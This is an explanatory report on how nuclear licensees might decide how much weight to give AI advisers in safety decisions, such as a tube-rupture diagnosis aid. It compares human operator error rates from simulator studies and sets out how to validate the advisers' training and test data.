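# Criteria for giving AI recommendations weight in nuclear safety decisions

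## What AI advice in a nuclear plant is and what giving it weight means

An AI adviser is a computer system containing machine learning that gives information or recommendations to a person, who makes the decision. At civil nuclear sites, such systems pick out possible flaws in weld scans, sort defect reports from plant staff, and draft or review safety documents. Others, most of them still in research, diagnose faults in a running reactor. In machine learning, an algorithm fits a model to a large set of examples, and the model then handles new cases without anyone having written its rules by hand. This suits tasks that engineers cannot reduce to rules, but it leaves inspectors without a full description of correct behaviour to compare the program against. The justification of nuclear software normally starts from such a description.

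The licensee, the organisation legally responsible for the safety of a nuclear site, must set how far an adviser's recommendations may change a decision and how much independent checking may be dropped because of them. Together, these limits are the weight of the advice. Giving advice more weight can make a plant safer if the advice is good, but it can also remove a check whose value shows only when the advice is wrong.

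### Who decides today, and what stands behind them

A crew staffs a reactor's control room day and night. A supervisor directs the work, and two or more operators watch the panels and move the controls. Many plants add an engineer who stands back from the panels and assesses the plant's condition independently. When something goes wrong, the crew works through written emergency procedures. The supervisor reads out a step, and an operator checks the instrument or turns the switch and reports the result. That result determines which step comes next or whether the crew moves to a different procedure.

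Many of these procedures took their present form after 1979, when the crew at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed. The rewritten procedures rely as far as possible on symptoms, such as measured pressures, temperatures and water levels, so a crew that cannot identify the fault can still keep the reactor cool. A system whose selling point is that it identifies the fault therefore offers something the crew does not always need.

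Automatic protection systems respond before the crew does, shutting down the reactor and starting emergency cooling pumps when a measured quantity passes a set limit. These actions follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), uses reactor protection as an example of plain automation. It defines autonomy as the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated.

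Engineering staff make most safety decisions over days or months, with colleagues checking their work, rather than in response to an alarm. They decide, for example, whether a flawed weld can stay in service for another year, how often to service a pump, and what the emergency procedures should contain. The regulator examines the licensee's arguments, inspects the site and can compel changes, but it does not run the plant. In the UK, the statutory regulator for nuclear safety is the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which can take enforcement action to make a licensee deal with a serious risk at once.

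Nuclear plants are designed with defence in depth, which means several layers of protection arranged so that the failure of one does not by itself lead to harm. Sound design and maintenance keep faults rare. Monitoring and control systems catch small deviations. Protection systems and emergency procedures deal with the accidents that designers planned for, further equipment limits the damage if the fuel melts, and off-site emergency plans protect the public if radioactive material escapes. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC expect the principle to hold for AI too, so that safety never depends entirely on one element.

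The layers must be able to fail separately, so counting them is not enough. If an adviser takes its data from the same faulty sensor as the crew, their agreement is little evidence that either is right. And if twenty reactors run the same model, any flaw in it is present at all twenty. The regulators discuss this possibility as common-cause failure.

### An example: the broken tube

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat from the fuel through thousands of thin metal tubes inside large vessels called steam generators. Separate water surrounds the tubes at less than half that pressure and boils into steam, which drives the turbine. In a steam generator tube rupture, a tube breaks and radioactive reactor water pours into the steam side, which should not be radioactive.

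In this accident, the reactor loses cooling water, which can escape from the plant. The containment, the strong building around the reactor, would normally hold a leak in, but the steam pipes run through its wall. If the damaged steam generator fills up, its relief valves can vent contaminated steam or water into the open air.

The crew sees pressure and water level falling in the reactor circuit, radiation alarms on the steam side, and a rising water level in one steam generator that the normal water supply does not explain. Other faults share some of these signs. A leak inside the containment also lowers pressure and level in the reactor circuit, and a broken steam pipe disturbs both circuits. Once the crew concludes that a tube has ruptured, it identifies the damaged generator and closes the valves around it. It then cools the reactor through the healthy generators and lowers the reactor's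 pressure until little or no water flows through the break. It must also stop the emergency pumps, which would otherwise keep feeding the leak. Stopping those pumps too soon during an ordinary leak could uncover the fuel, so the procedures set conditions the crew must confirm first.

Suppose a plant installs an AI adviser in this control room. It receives the alarms and several hundred instrument readings, but it cannot move a valve or stop a pump. A few minutes after the first alarm, it displays a diagnosis of tube rupture in steam generator B and recommends the tube-rupture procedure.

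The adviser can be wrong in several ways. It may show a tube rupture when the real fault is a leak inside the containment, which is a false alarm for one event and a miss for the other. It may stay blank during a real rupture. It may also name the right event but the wrong generator. This is perhaps the worst case, because nearly everything on the screen is correct, and a crew that acts on it shuts off a healthy generator while the damaged one keeps filling. None of these errors disables the automatic protection, which shuts the reactor down whatever the screen shows. The emergency procedures also have their own diagnostic steps. A bad recommendation therefore does harm only if the crew accepts it, and how likely that is depends on the weight they give it.

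### The steps of weight

Operators already give machines a good deal of weight. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that operators learn to trust their gauges and alarms because these are reliable and predictable, and because an operator can usually spot a faulty one by comparing it with another instrument. Operators can even memorise the logic circuits. Many modern AI systems give the user little information about how the inputs led to an output, so operators cannot trust them for the same reasons.

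For an adviser, weight rises in steps. The table sets them out for the tube rupture.

| Step | What the supervisor does | What a wrong recommendation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | Works through the procedures as if the screen were off | Distract, at most |
| Read after one's own judgement | Reaches a diagnosis from the instruments, then looks at the screen | Shake a correct diagnosis, or leave the crew surer of a wrong one |
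| Read before one's own judgement | Looks at the screen, then turns to the instruments | Steer which instruments the crew checks and how it reads them |
| Followed unless contradicted | Opens the recommended procedure and changes course only if something plainly conflicts | Keep the crew in the wrong procedure until a conflict shows |
| Followed with a check removed | Opens the recommended procedure, and the plant no longer requires the engineer's separate diagnosis | Go unnoticed where the engineer would have caught it |

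If the crew sees the AI adviser's screen before making its own judgement rather than after, the plant may have only one independent diagnosis instead of two, because the crew may react to the AI's diagnosis rather than form its own. This can happen even if the adviser, the instruments and the people stay the same.

Crews can come to give AI advice more weight without anyone deciding that they should. The regulators say that an operator may stop monitoring a system that usually works well, and is then no longer an effective backup to it. Removing a check, by contrast, requires the licensee to change a procedure, a staffing rule or a maintenance schedule. Someone has to sign off on that change, so it is the natural point to ask for evidence.

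AI advice can affect nuclear safety even outside the control room and outside emergencies. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that analyses turbine maintenance records and identifies work the plant could cut. The turbine is not a safety system, but with less maintenance it may have more unnecessary shutdowns. Each one can force the reactor to shut down too, so the reactor's safety systems face more demands than they should.

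Giving AI advice too little weight is also a fault. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which a British safety consultancy wrote for ONR, mentions an AI sensor that produces so many false positives that operators come to ignore even its genuine alarms. If the tube-rupture adviser identifies the damaged generator faster and more reliably than crews do, a plant that ignores it is less safe than it could be. Adelard says operators should give AI output "appropriate weight", which can mean more than they give it now.

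### Levels of authority

Weight concerns what people do with an AI system's output, while authority is what the system may do by itself, which its designers decide in advance. Adelard distinguishes four levels of authority.

An *informative* system presents data and leaves the interpretation to the operator. In the example, it might put the radiation readings from every steam line on one screen. It can still go wrong by showing something false or by leaving out the reading that matters, and the omission is harder to notice. An *advisory* system, such as the tube-rupture adviser, suggests an interpretation or an action that a person must actively accept. A *limited control* system takes simple actions within a narrow range, such as closing a single valve on generator B, while an operator can intervene or veto. A *fully autonomous* system plans and carries out sequences of actions across several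 connected systems. In the example, it would cool the reactor, lower its pressure and stop the pumps with little human oversight.

*Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a 2025 report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, adopts another scale, from the US, that runs from 0 (no AI) to 4 (machines decide without human intervention). Levels 1 and 2 both leave the decision with a person, so the tube-rupture adviser would fall at one of those levels.

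A companion document, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), rates the risk of each level as low for informative and advisory systems, medium for limited control and high for full autonomy. Adelard warns that these ratings are relative, and that an informative or advisory system could still pose a high risk if it could mislead operators in decisions about critical plant operations, as the tube-rupture adviser could.

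The route map's examples of AI with minimal safety risk include tools that draw an operator's attention to particular alerts and chat-style assistants for operators. The licensee must be able to show non-interference, meaning that a failure of the AI cannot disturb the safety functions. Isolating the computer from the plant's equipment is not enough to show this for an adviser, because its advice can still affect the safety functions through the person reading it. Adelard acknowledge in the companion report that AI with no direct connection to safety functions may still inform people who can affect them. A claim of non-interference for the tube-rupture adviser would therefore have to cover the crew's behaviour as well as the wiring.

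When crews follow an advisory system's recommendations by habit and no longer make a separate diagnosis, the system has most of the practical influence of one with control, even though its formal authority has not changed.

### Grading by autonomy and consequence

The three regulators grade uses of AI along two axes. One is autonomy, from helping a person decide to acting with little or no human intervention. The other is how badly a failure could affect safety or security. Dividing each axis in two gives four regions:

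- **Low autonomy, minor consequences.** Developers may have more flexibility here.
- **High autonomy, minor consequences.** The licensee has to keep the system's performance from degrading, and people may have less time to step in when it fails.
- **Low autonomy, significant consequences.** A person can verify the output before anyone acts on it. Tools that help to design or maintain safety systems are the regulators' example. Verification has to be robust, because an error that nobody reveals could do serious damage.
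- **High autonomy, significant consequences.** Either the AI has to work properly or some sturdier system has to contain its failures. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms could fall here.

For the high-consequence uses, the regulators separate low from high autonomy by time, because people may be able to verify an output but not soon enough. The tube-rupture adviser nominally has low autonomy, since the supervisor decides, but that holds only while the crew has the time and attention to check its advice. A supervisor trying to isolate a generator before it fills, with dozens of alarms sounding, may have the authority to reject the advice but no practical way to judge it. The adviser then moves towards the region of the chart where the AI has to be right. The joint paper does not itself place a diagnostic adviser on the chart or claim that the chart can quantify risk.

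Adelard also consider whether anyone would notice the failure. A failure with a minor effect on safety functions rates as low risk if monitors or people can readily detect it and as medium if they cannot. If the effect is significant, the ratings are medium and high respectively. Outputs that are plausible but wrong are hard to detect, such as "tube rupture, generator A" when the break is in B. The same adviser can therefore rate as low risk on Adelard's scale of authority and as medium or high on the scale of consequence, depending on how much the licensee relies on it. The consequence rating is more useful for deciding how much weight to give the advice. Adelard leave the frequency of failures out of the grading because it may be hard to determine for a learned model.

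### Where AI is in use in late 2026

Most of the AI in use at nuclear organisations is still far from this example. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes *IEEE Spectrum* as reporting that nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI for their operations this year, and that most have accepted. The product is an assistant that searches technical documents and records of past events. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), lists a troubleshooting function as still in development, as does Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Reactor developers use AI to check designs and prepare permit paperwork, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the US regulator wants its own tools to cut administrative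 work and find information faster. In inspection, models sift scan data and point human inspectors to areas worth a closer look, though in 2025 the IAEA described most proposed plant applications as still in pilot phases. The exception is control, where POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports that Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker NVIDIA are working towards a demonstration reactor that AI would run autonomously. For the UK, Adelard place AI in control rooms in the last phase of their programme, three to ten years away, and judge that the industry is still early in the first phase.

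### What the evidence has to settle

Suppose the licensee in the example wants its crews to follow the adviser unless something contradicts it, and later wants to drop the engineer's separate diagnosis. It first needs to know whether the advice is better than what it replaces. An adviser that names the wrong generator once in a hundred ruptures may be poor or excellent, depending on how often crews make the same mistake, so someone has to measure the crews' error rate too.

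It also matters whether the developers tested the AI on the right data. Real tube ruptures are rare, so most of the examples are simulated, and a simulator's instruments do not stick, drift or go missing unless someone programs them to. The licensee has to know which plant conditions and inputs the test results hold for.

An AI adviser that scores well on its own may not help the supervisor make better decisions. The supervisor might check less, or lose time disputing a correct recommendation. Only the combined performance of crew and adviser affects safety, and it could be worse than that of either one alone.

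Something other than the adviser has to catch its errors before the generator fills, such as a procedure step, a second person or a simple rule that blocks an unsafe output. This requirement is harder to meet as the advice is given more weight, because the last step in the table removes one of those safeguards.

Finally, all this may stop being true as sensors age and plants change. According to Adelard, retraining a model changes its behaviour in ways developers cannot feasibly predict, so they should expect new errors as well as fixes. A licensee that removed a check because of last year's tests may now be relying on a system that behaves differently from the one tested.

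## How often human operators make errors

Human reliability analysis, a part of plant risk assessment, estimates the crew's error rate, which the tube-rupture adviser has to beat. The field has about fifty methods, and many of the older ones rest on little data. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft review by staff of the US regulator, concede that the uncertainties have sometimes been large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. Training simulators now supply much better data, but these data are best for simple tasks and poorest for diagnosis, which is the adviser's job.

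### What counts as an error

A human error probability is the number of errors on a task divided by the number of opportunities to make them, under stated conditions. Both numbers depend on how finely the task is divided. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes two large collections of simulator data that divide tasks differently. SACADA, the US regulator's system, treats isolating a ruptured steam generator as one item, although it takes four actions: stopping the backup feedwater, closing the drain line, adjusting the relief valve and shutting the main steam valve. HuREX, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, counts each order and each action separately, which would make eight items. Shutting the wrong steam valve is therefore one error in one opportunity under SACADA, but one in eight under HuREX.

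A departure from the procedure is not always an error. Park, Boring and Ulrich (2024) re-examined the Korean data for the US regulator in *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability*. They explain that the HuREX analysts distinguish mere departures from "unsafe acts", which could harm the plant's safety directly or indirectly. The analysts also note whether the operator left something out or did the wrong thing.

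Measured error rates also depend on whether corrected errors count. HuREX analysts count the original error and record any correction separately. In digital control rooms, they found 27 errors in gathering information over roughly 22,800 opportunities, and the crews corrected 15 of them. The error rate is 0.12% with the corrected errors included and 0.05% without them. A developer who scores an AI adviser on its final answer should compare it with the lower rate.

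### Why the conditions matter

Xing and colleagues sort the evidence on working conditions under twenty headings. Three set the starting probability of error for a task: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other seventeen, including display quality, time pressure, interruptions and fatigue, adjust that probability. In the tube rupture, a failed radiation monitor would raise the starting probability because the crew would be working with incomplete information. A screen that made two generators' readings easy to confuse would further raise the probability of error.

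Operators are more likely to make mistakes when they hurry, and even a crew that makes none may run out of time before the generator fills. The US method assigns a separate probability to running out of time, which depends on how much the time needed and the time available vary.

Using Korean data, Kim and colleagues estimate an error probability of 0.043% for gathering information when the crew has no urgent extra tasks. The probability rises about 4.5 times, to roughly 0.19%, when the crew does have such tasks, as in the first minutes of an emergency. Errors in carrying out actions depend on whether several faults have started at once and whether the procedure provides a caution where one is needed. Kim and colleagues found no condition with a significant effect on errors in interpreting the situation, but this is probably because there were so few such errors to analyse, and it does not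 show that diagnosis is immune to pressure.

### Where the numbers come from

Real emergencies are too rare to show how often operators make errors. A plant's event reports are of limited help because they describe what went wrong but not how often the same task was done correctly. Most of the data therefore come from full-scope simulators, replica control rooms driven by a model of the whole plant, where licensed crews train regularly.

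For HuREX, the Korean institute collected records of 165 training sessions held between 2017 and 2019 in simulators of the APR-1400, a Korean reactor with a fully digital control room. Thirty-seven of the sessions simulated steam generator tube ruptures, and thirty of those also included a failure of the steam-side radiation detectors, the computerised procedures or the emergency injection pumps. Specialists use the video and simulator logs to divide the crew's work into small tasks of 22 types, such as reading a value or closing a valve. Kim and colleagues report a table of 45,000 rows from this reactor type alone.

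In SACADA, the people who write a training scenario list what they expect the crew to do, and after the session the plant's own staff enter whether the crew did it. One of the fourteen items in a tube-rupture scenario is to lower the reactor's pressure far enough to stop the emergency pumps within nine minutes of reaching the target temperature, and before a relief valve opens or the generator's level goes off the scale. Because the work is part of training, the database grows with every session. Kim and colleagues used about 18,000 entries from one type of plant with conventional panels. However, two scenario writers may divide the same accident into different items. The Korean method is more consistent, but it needs specialists to review each session.

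Even 18,000 entries are too few to cover every combination of conditions. SACADA's categories allow between 60,000 and 3 million combinations for each kind of mental work, so most have no data. Xing and colleagues therefore also draw on other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used a cheaper method based on two simplified simulators. Rancor models a pared-down small reactor, and the Korean Compact Nuclear Simulator models a 900-megawatt plant. Thirty-six licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students, who are much easier to recruit, took part. The researchers present the method as a supplement to full-scope studies and hope to learn how to infer full-scope results from simpler ones. Participants worked alone, so they gave no orders and had no colleague to notice their slips. Rancor also lacks the kind of diagnosis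 task that HuREX records.

### Error probabilities by task

The table gives some of Park and colleagues' figures for licensed operators. Each cell shows the number of errors and opportunities for error, then the estimated error probability with a 90% interval in brackets.

| Task | Crews in full-scope simulators (HuREX) | Operators alone on the Compact Nuclear Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting: checking an alarm | 1 in 1,387; 0.11% (0.01–0.28%) | 1 in 182; 0.82% (0.10–2.1%) |
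| Detecting: checking an indicator | 19 in 9,572; 0.20% (0.13–0.29%) | 10 in 1,786; 0.59% (0.33–0.91%) |
| Diagnosing: naming the fault | 0 in 12; 3.8% (0.02–14.5%) | 0 in 17; 2.8% (0.01–10.5%) |
| Diagnosing: judging the plant's overall state | 1 in 197; 0.76% (0.09–2.0%) | 0 in 30; 1.6% (0.01–6.2%) |
| Planning: moving to another procedure | 1 in 253; 0.59% (0.07–1.5%) | 0 in 30; 1.6% (0.01–6.2%) |
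| Planning: ordering an action | 53 in 830; 6.4% (5.1–7.9%) | No crew to give orders to |
| Carrying out: a simple switch or valve | 37 in 2,762; 1.4% (1.0–1.7%) | 8 in 1,041; 0.82% (0.42–1.3%) |
| Carrying out: continuous adjustment, such as a controlled cooldown | 29 in 556; 5.3% (3.8–6.9%) | 1 in 128; 1.2% (0.14–3.0%) |

The HuREX planning figures come from older control rooms with conventional panels and paper procedures, and the other HuREX figures come from digital control rooms. The estimates are Bayesian, with a prior that contains almost no information about the error rate. In practice, this means adding 0.5 to the number of errors and 1 to the number of opportunities for error, so that a task with no recorded errors does not get a probability of zero.

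Crews read instruments very reliably. They are far less reliable when giving orders for an action or steering a process by hand.

The licensee can learn very little about diagnosis from the table. No crew named the wrong fault, but there were only twelve opportunities, and the 3.8% is half an error divided by thirteen. The interval's upper bound is about 900 times its lower bound. The many simulated accidents probably produced so few recorded diagnoses because crews diagnose mostly by following procedures. When a crew works through a flowchart to identify the accident, HuREX analysts record it as comparing a reading with a limit and moving to another step. A crew that ends up in the wrong procedure may therefore appear in the data as having misread a water level.

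The intervals are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if each opportunity for error were an independent trial, when the same crews supplied thousands of them. Kim and colleagues list differences between crews, between scenarios and between tasks of the same type as further sources of uncertainty.

Pooling the HuREX column, including the task types left out of the table, gives 189 errors in 31,962 opportunities, a human error rate of 0.6%. Seven in ten of those opportunities were instrument readings, so the rate mostly describes the work that crews do best. A diagnostic adviser that was wrong 0.6% of the time would match this rate, but that would not show whether it was better or worse than a crew at diagnosis.

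Error rates can vary widely even within one type of task. Licensed operators made errors in 15 of 43 continuous adjustments on Rancor, or about 35%, compared with 1.2% on the Compact Nuclear Simulator and 5.3% in the full-scope simulators. The three cases involved different equipment and different jobs.

### From single tasks to a whole response

Risk assessments usually need the chance that a crew fails at a whole response, which involves many tasks. Kim and colleagues work through "feed and bleed", a last resort for when every supply of water to the steam generators has failed. The crew pumps water straight into the reactor and lets it out again through valves, which carries the heat away. If the response has several essential parts with error probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and any one failure spoils it, the probability of failing is

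1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

One analyst searched SACADA for similar situations and found 2 failures in 155 at monitoring, 4 in 1,169 at deciding and 1 in 420 at acting. The formula combines these into a failure rate of 1.9%. Another team used the same database and the same three parts but accepted only exact matches for the conditions. It got 6.1%, mainly because its rate for deciding was 5.3% rather than 0.34%. A third team divided the response into eleven parts and got 3.9%. The Korean data gave 7.8% for a different plant with a tighter time margin, which the analysts reduced to 3.9% by assuming that a later step in the procedure would catch half the errors.

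An adviser that got feed and bleed wrong 3% of the time would have a lower error rate than three of these four final estimates and a higher one than the fourth. Its developer could choose whichever comparison was most favorable and still quote the estimate accurately.

### Who catches the errors

An AI adviser might replace one of the checks a crew already makes, so it matters how often those checks catch errors. In the digital control rooms, crews corrected more than half of their information-gathering errors but only 10 of 77 errors in carrying out actions. They made one error in interpreting the situation and did not correct it. In the older control rooms, crews corrected two of eight interpretation errors. These numbers are small, but they suggest that crews tend not to correct a misunderstanding of what is happening.

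Digital screens seem to help crews correct information-gathering errors but make action errors harder to correct. Crews with conventional panels left 65% of their information-gathering errors uncorrected, compared with 44% in digital control rooms. For action errors, the figures were 55% with conventional panels and 87% in digital rooms. Park and colleagues suggest that large shared displays make information easier to check, while having to find the right screen adds work when someone has to act. The comparison is rough because the figures for conventional panels are based on 17 and 20 errors.

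People working alone rarely caught their own mistakes. On the Compact Nuclear Simulator, licensed operators corrected 3 of 27 errors, and students corrected none of 82. On the simpler Rancor simulator, operators corrected 12 of 52 and students 6 of 68. Some Rancor participants noticed a slip within seconds and went back. On the Compact Nuclear Simulator, all three corrections came later, when the procedure led the operator back to the same task or a related one, so some apparent self-checking is the result of good procedure design.

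None of these studies measured peer-checking directly. Park and colleagues infer its effect by comparing operators working alone with full crews. On the Compact Nuclear Simulator, operators alone failed to correct 92% of information-gathering errors, while crews failed to correct 44%. For errors in actions, the rates were nearly the same, at 89% and 87%. The crews also had different equipment, so peer-checking may not account for all of the improvement in information gathering. Still, the results fit poorly with one established method, which multiplies the error probability by 0.1 where operators can review their own work and by 0.5 where there is an extra crew member. Park and colleagues say that these multipliers may need adjusting. An analyst who assumes that self-review catches nine errors in ten will set a human baseline with a much lower error rate than these experiments found, and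 an AI adviser could be unfairly judged worse than human operators as a result.

No one has measured how often the engineer who stands back from the panels fails to correct errors. Kim and colleagues' method assumes a rate between 14% and 50%, based on a general rule about how far one person's mistakes depend on another's. A licensee that wants to drop the engineer's separate diagnosis therefore has no measurement of how much error correction it would lose.

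Park and colleagues also studied automation, using Rancor start-ups in which participants moved the control rods either by hand or with an automatic function. Automation reduced the number of steps, but students were about four times as likely to make errors on the automated tasks. They were supposed to keep the core temperature below 399°C while the power rose, and many stopped watching it. Licensed operators were about 1.7 times as likely to make errors with automation, but this difference was not statistically significant. The students' result was significant only at the lenient 90% level. The automatic function was ordinary control equipment that gave no advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about how crews would treat an adviser.

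### Twenty-two errors in 518 checks

*Quantifying Interface-Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent figure from a study of how confusing screens cause errors. Six graduate students with some training in plant operation looked up and checked readings spread over several displays. They made 22 errors in 518 checks, or 4.25%. The best two made errors in 2.3% of their checks and the worst in 7.0%.

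That is about twenty times the HuREX figure for checking an indicator, and the study's design and scoring help explain the gap. The researchers planted traps modelled on real events at Chinese plants, such as instrument codes that differ only in the last letter. The participants were not licensed operators, and they did not face a full emergency procedure or the pressures of a working plant. The strict scoring also counted hesitating or giving up as an error, which accounted for four of the 22. Without those four, the rate falls to 3.5%.

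Xiao and colleagues take the results as evidence that confusing interfaces cause errors, but every scenario contained traps, so there was no ordinary version to compare with. Their analysis of 59 event reports does not settle the question either. Events involving interface problems had 2.35 times the odds of also involving a departure from a procedure or a flaw in one, but the 95% interval (0.57 to 9.68) is compatible with no effect. The experiment is useful for finding labels that people mix up, but its 4.25% error rate would be far too lenient a baseline for an AI tool that reads instruments.

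### When the procedures run out

Nearly all the figures so far describe people following procedures. Advice might be most useful where procedures do not quite fit, but we have the least data on human performance in those situations. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, reanalysed recordings of five licensed crews at the Halden simulator in Norway. In 2014, the original researchers had designed two accidents that the crews could not handle well by following procedures alone.

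In one case, a small leak opened in steam generator 2 after about twelve minutes. Eight minutes later, a tube in generator 3 began to fail and gradually ruptured fully. The crew needed to isolate both generators, but the large rupture hid the signs of the small leak. Radiation from a big leak can also register on neighbouring detectors, an effect operators call "shine", so the crew could have attributed generator 2's readings to the rupture in generator 3.

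Two of the five crews found out that both generators were leaking. One kept both possibilities open from the start, asked for information about generator 2 and made sure it got an answer. A field operator, played by the experimenters, phoned the other crew to tell them. All five crews released some radioactive material to the atmosphere, one of them intentionally.

All three crews that missed the second leak had considered that there might be one. Two of them sent someone to take samples and never followed up. In the third crew, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor (the engineer's role in the example) suggested several times that the crew test generator 2, but the supervisor disagreed and did nothing. An adviser that displayed "possible leak in generator 2" would have repeated a possibility these crews had already considered. It might have led them to act, or the supervisor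 might have overruled its recommendation too.

The other accident involved leaks in the cooling system that the crew could not isolate. The procedures did not require anyone to search for the leaks, although the expert who scored the crews considered searching the best course. Two crews searched hard, one made a limited attempt and two did not try. Searching did not slow the crews down. The crew that did best in the accident involving the two steam generators came third of five in this one, so even a good crew's performance is not a stable baseline.

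Andersen and colleagues think that following the procedures may have made the crews more attached to their first explanation, but they describe their findings as exploratory. The crews worked in a simulator of a plant other than their own, and one expert scored them from one to five. Neither accident gives a usable error probability. If three crews in five miss something, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to about 90%.

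### What a fair comparison needs

The licensee would have to test crews and the tube-rupture adviser on the same accidents in a full-scope simulator. The set should include difficult cases, such as ruptures with failed radiation detectors and simultaneous leaks in two steam generators. If it contains only textbook ruptures, both will do well, and the licensee will learn nothing about the cases where advice could matter.

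The adviser and the crew need the same information at the same time. If the adviser is tested on clean data while the crew copes with a stuck gauge, the adviser has the easier test. The crew has the advantage of being able to send someone to take a sample. If that is how crews really find the damaged generator, the comparison should allow it and either give the adviser the result when it arrives or accept that the adviser must do without. Both should also have the same deadline, and a correct diagnosis from either should count as a failure if it comes after the generator has filled.

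The scoring rules need to be set before anyone sees the results. Naming the wrong generator is plainly an error, but the rules also need to cover the answer "we can't tell which yet". At Halden, the most successful crew in the two-generator accident took that attitude. If a crew gets credit for holding back, an adviser that reports it is unsure should too. If hesitation counts as an error for people, a blank screen should count as one for the adviser.

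Human operators and the AI should also have the same chance to recover from errors. Either both are judged on their first answer, or both can revise it as more readings come in.

Finally, the AI has to be compared with a full crew using its procedures, including the engineer if the plant has one. An adviser that outperforms a student at a screen or an operator working alone may still be worse than the crew it is meant to help.

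## How data and algorithms are validated before use

The supplier of the tube-rupture adviser will provide a test report, probably with a headline figure such as 98% of accidents diagnosed correctly. Before comparing that figure with its own crews' performance, the licensee has to find out which accidents the supplier tested, how closely they resembled the training examples, and which kinds of error the figure leaves out. Engineers call this work verification (checking that a system meets its specification) and validation (checking that it does the job needed in its real setting). A learned model has no complete specification, so most of the work is validation, which starts with the data.

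### Checking the data

The data for a diagnosis model form a table. Each row holds the instrument readings at one moment and a label giving the correct diagnosis, such as "rupture, generator B". The rows from one accident, in time order, make up a run.

The licensee first needs to know where each simulator run came from. IAEA guidance calls for a record of how artificial data was generated, including the models, assumptions and processing steps. For the adviser, this record includes the simulator version, the plant it represents, and any step that smoothed or rescaled the readings. If the simulated relief valves are larger than the real ones, some pressures will be wrong in every run, and further tests on the same simulator will not reveal the error.

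Simulator data is easy to label by fault, because whoever sets up the run chooses the fault. Deciding when the label should begin is harder, because a small rupture may barely change the instrument readings for the first minute. If the developer labels that minute of data "rupture", the model has to distinguish it from normal data that looks the same. Labeling it "normal" means the model is scored as correct when it fails to report a real rupture.

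People label plant records, and their labels can contradict each other. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines public, non-nuclear datasets that researchers use to compare programs for classifying time series. In one dataset, some series appear in both the training and the test data with conflicting labels. A standard classifier got 98.6% of the other test series right but none of the repeated ones, because their test labels contradicted the labels it was trained on.

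The licensee also has to check the data for readings from frozen, drifting or disconnected sensors. Developers usually remove these before training, which makes the model easier to train but can leave it unprepared for faulty readings in the plant. The installed model will receive raw readings, so any cleaning method applied to the training data must also work in real time, using only current and past readings.

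Finally, the runs have to cover the conditions the adviser will meet: different break sizes, power levels and damaged generators, with and without other equipment out of service. *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) uses a simulator of a Chinese pressurised water reactor and includes three types of accident with twenty break sizes each. Every run starts at full power, so even with a perfect score the licensee could not judge how well the method would diagnose a rupture during start-up.

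The IAEA advises against assuming anything about a model's performance outside its validated range, which is the range of plant conditions and inputs covered by its test data. A model can also be wrong within that range. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) illustrates how a learned model can have defects between test cases, where even thorough testing misses them. A model that is right about a 5% break and a 7.5% break may still be wrong about a 6% break.

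Most models also cover only a few of the events that crews may face. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2019), from the licensee Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, count more than 200 abnormal events that operators have to diagnose. A model trained on four accidents may be excellent at telling those four apart, but it cannot correctly identify any of the others.

### Keeping the test data separate

Developers divide their data into three sets. They train the model on the training data, use the validation data to choose settings and compare versions, and save the test data for the final score. The name "validation data" is misleading, because these data help shape the model and so cannot show that it is fit for use. ONR's 2021 report notes that validation data are often a sample of the training data. Only the test data can provide independent evidence, and only if no information from them has reached the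 model before the final test.

Simulated accident data are easy to divide badly. The 2024 study of the Chinese reactor has 17,200 rows of loss-of-coolant data, equivalent to only twenty runs of 860 seconds each at one row per second. The study divides its data in the ratio 6:2:2, which can produce a hard test or an easy one depending on how the split is made. If a developer divides whole runs, twelve breaks go into training, four into validation and four into the test, so the model has to diagnose break sizes it has not seen.

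If the developer shuffles the individual rows instead, every break ends up in all three sets. Each neighbour of a test row has a 60% chance of being in the training data. The chance that at least one of the two rows a second away is there is

1 − 0.4² = 84%.

Readings change very little in a second, so the model can score well by finding the most similar training row and repeating its label. A good score would therefore not show whether the model could diagnose a break that was not in the data.

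Two studies from outside the nuclear industry show how much overlap between training and test data can inflate scores. In one of the datasets in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, 79 of 173 test series are exact copies of training series. The classifier got every copy right but only 68.1% of the rest, so its overall score would be about 83%. *UniqueShip* (2026) concerns programs that classify ships by their underwater noise. When the researchers kept all recordings of each ship in the same set, the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell by 13 to 14 points on one dataset and by 61 on another. The programs had apparently been recognising individual ships. A diagnosis model could likewise recognise individual simulator runs, although the size of the effect would differ.

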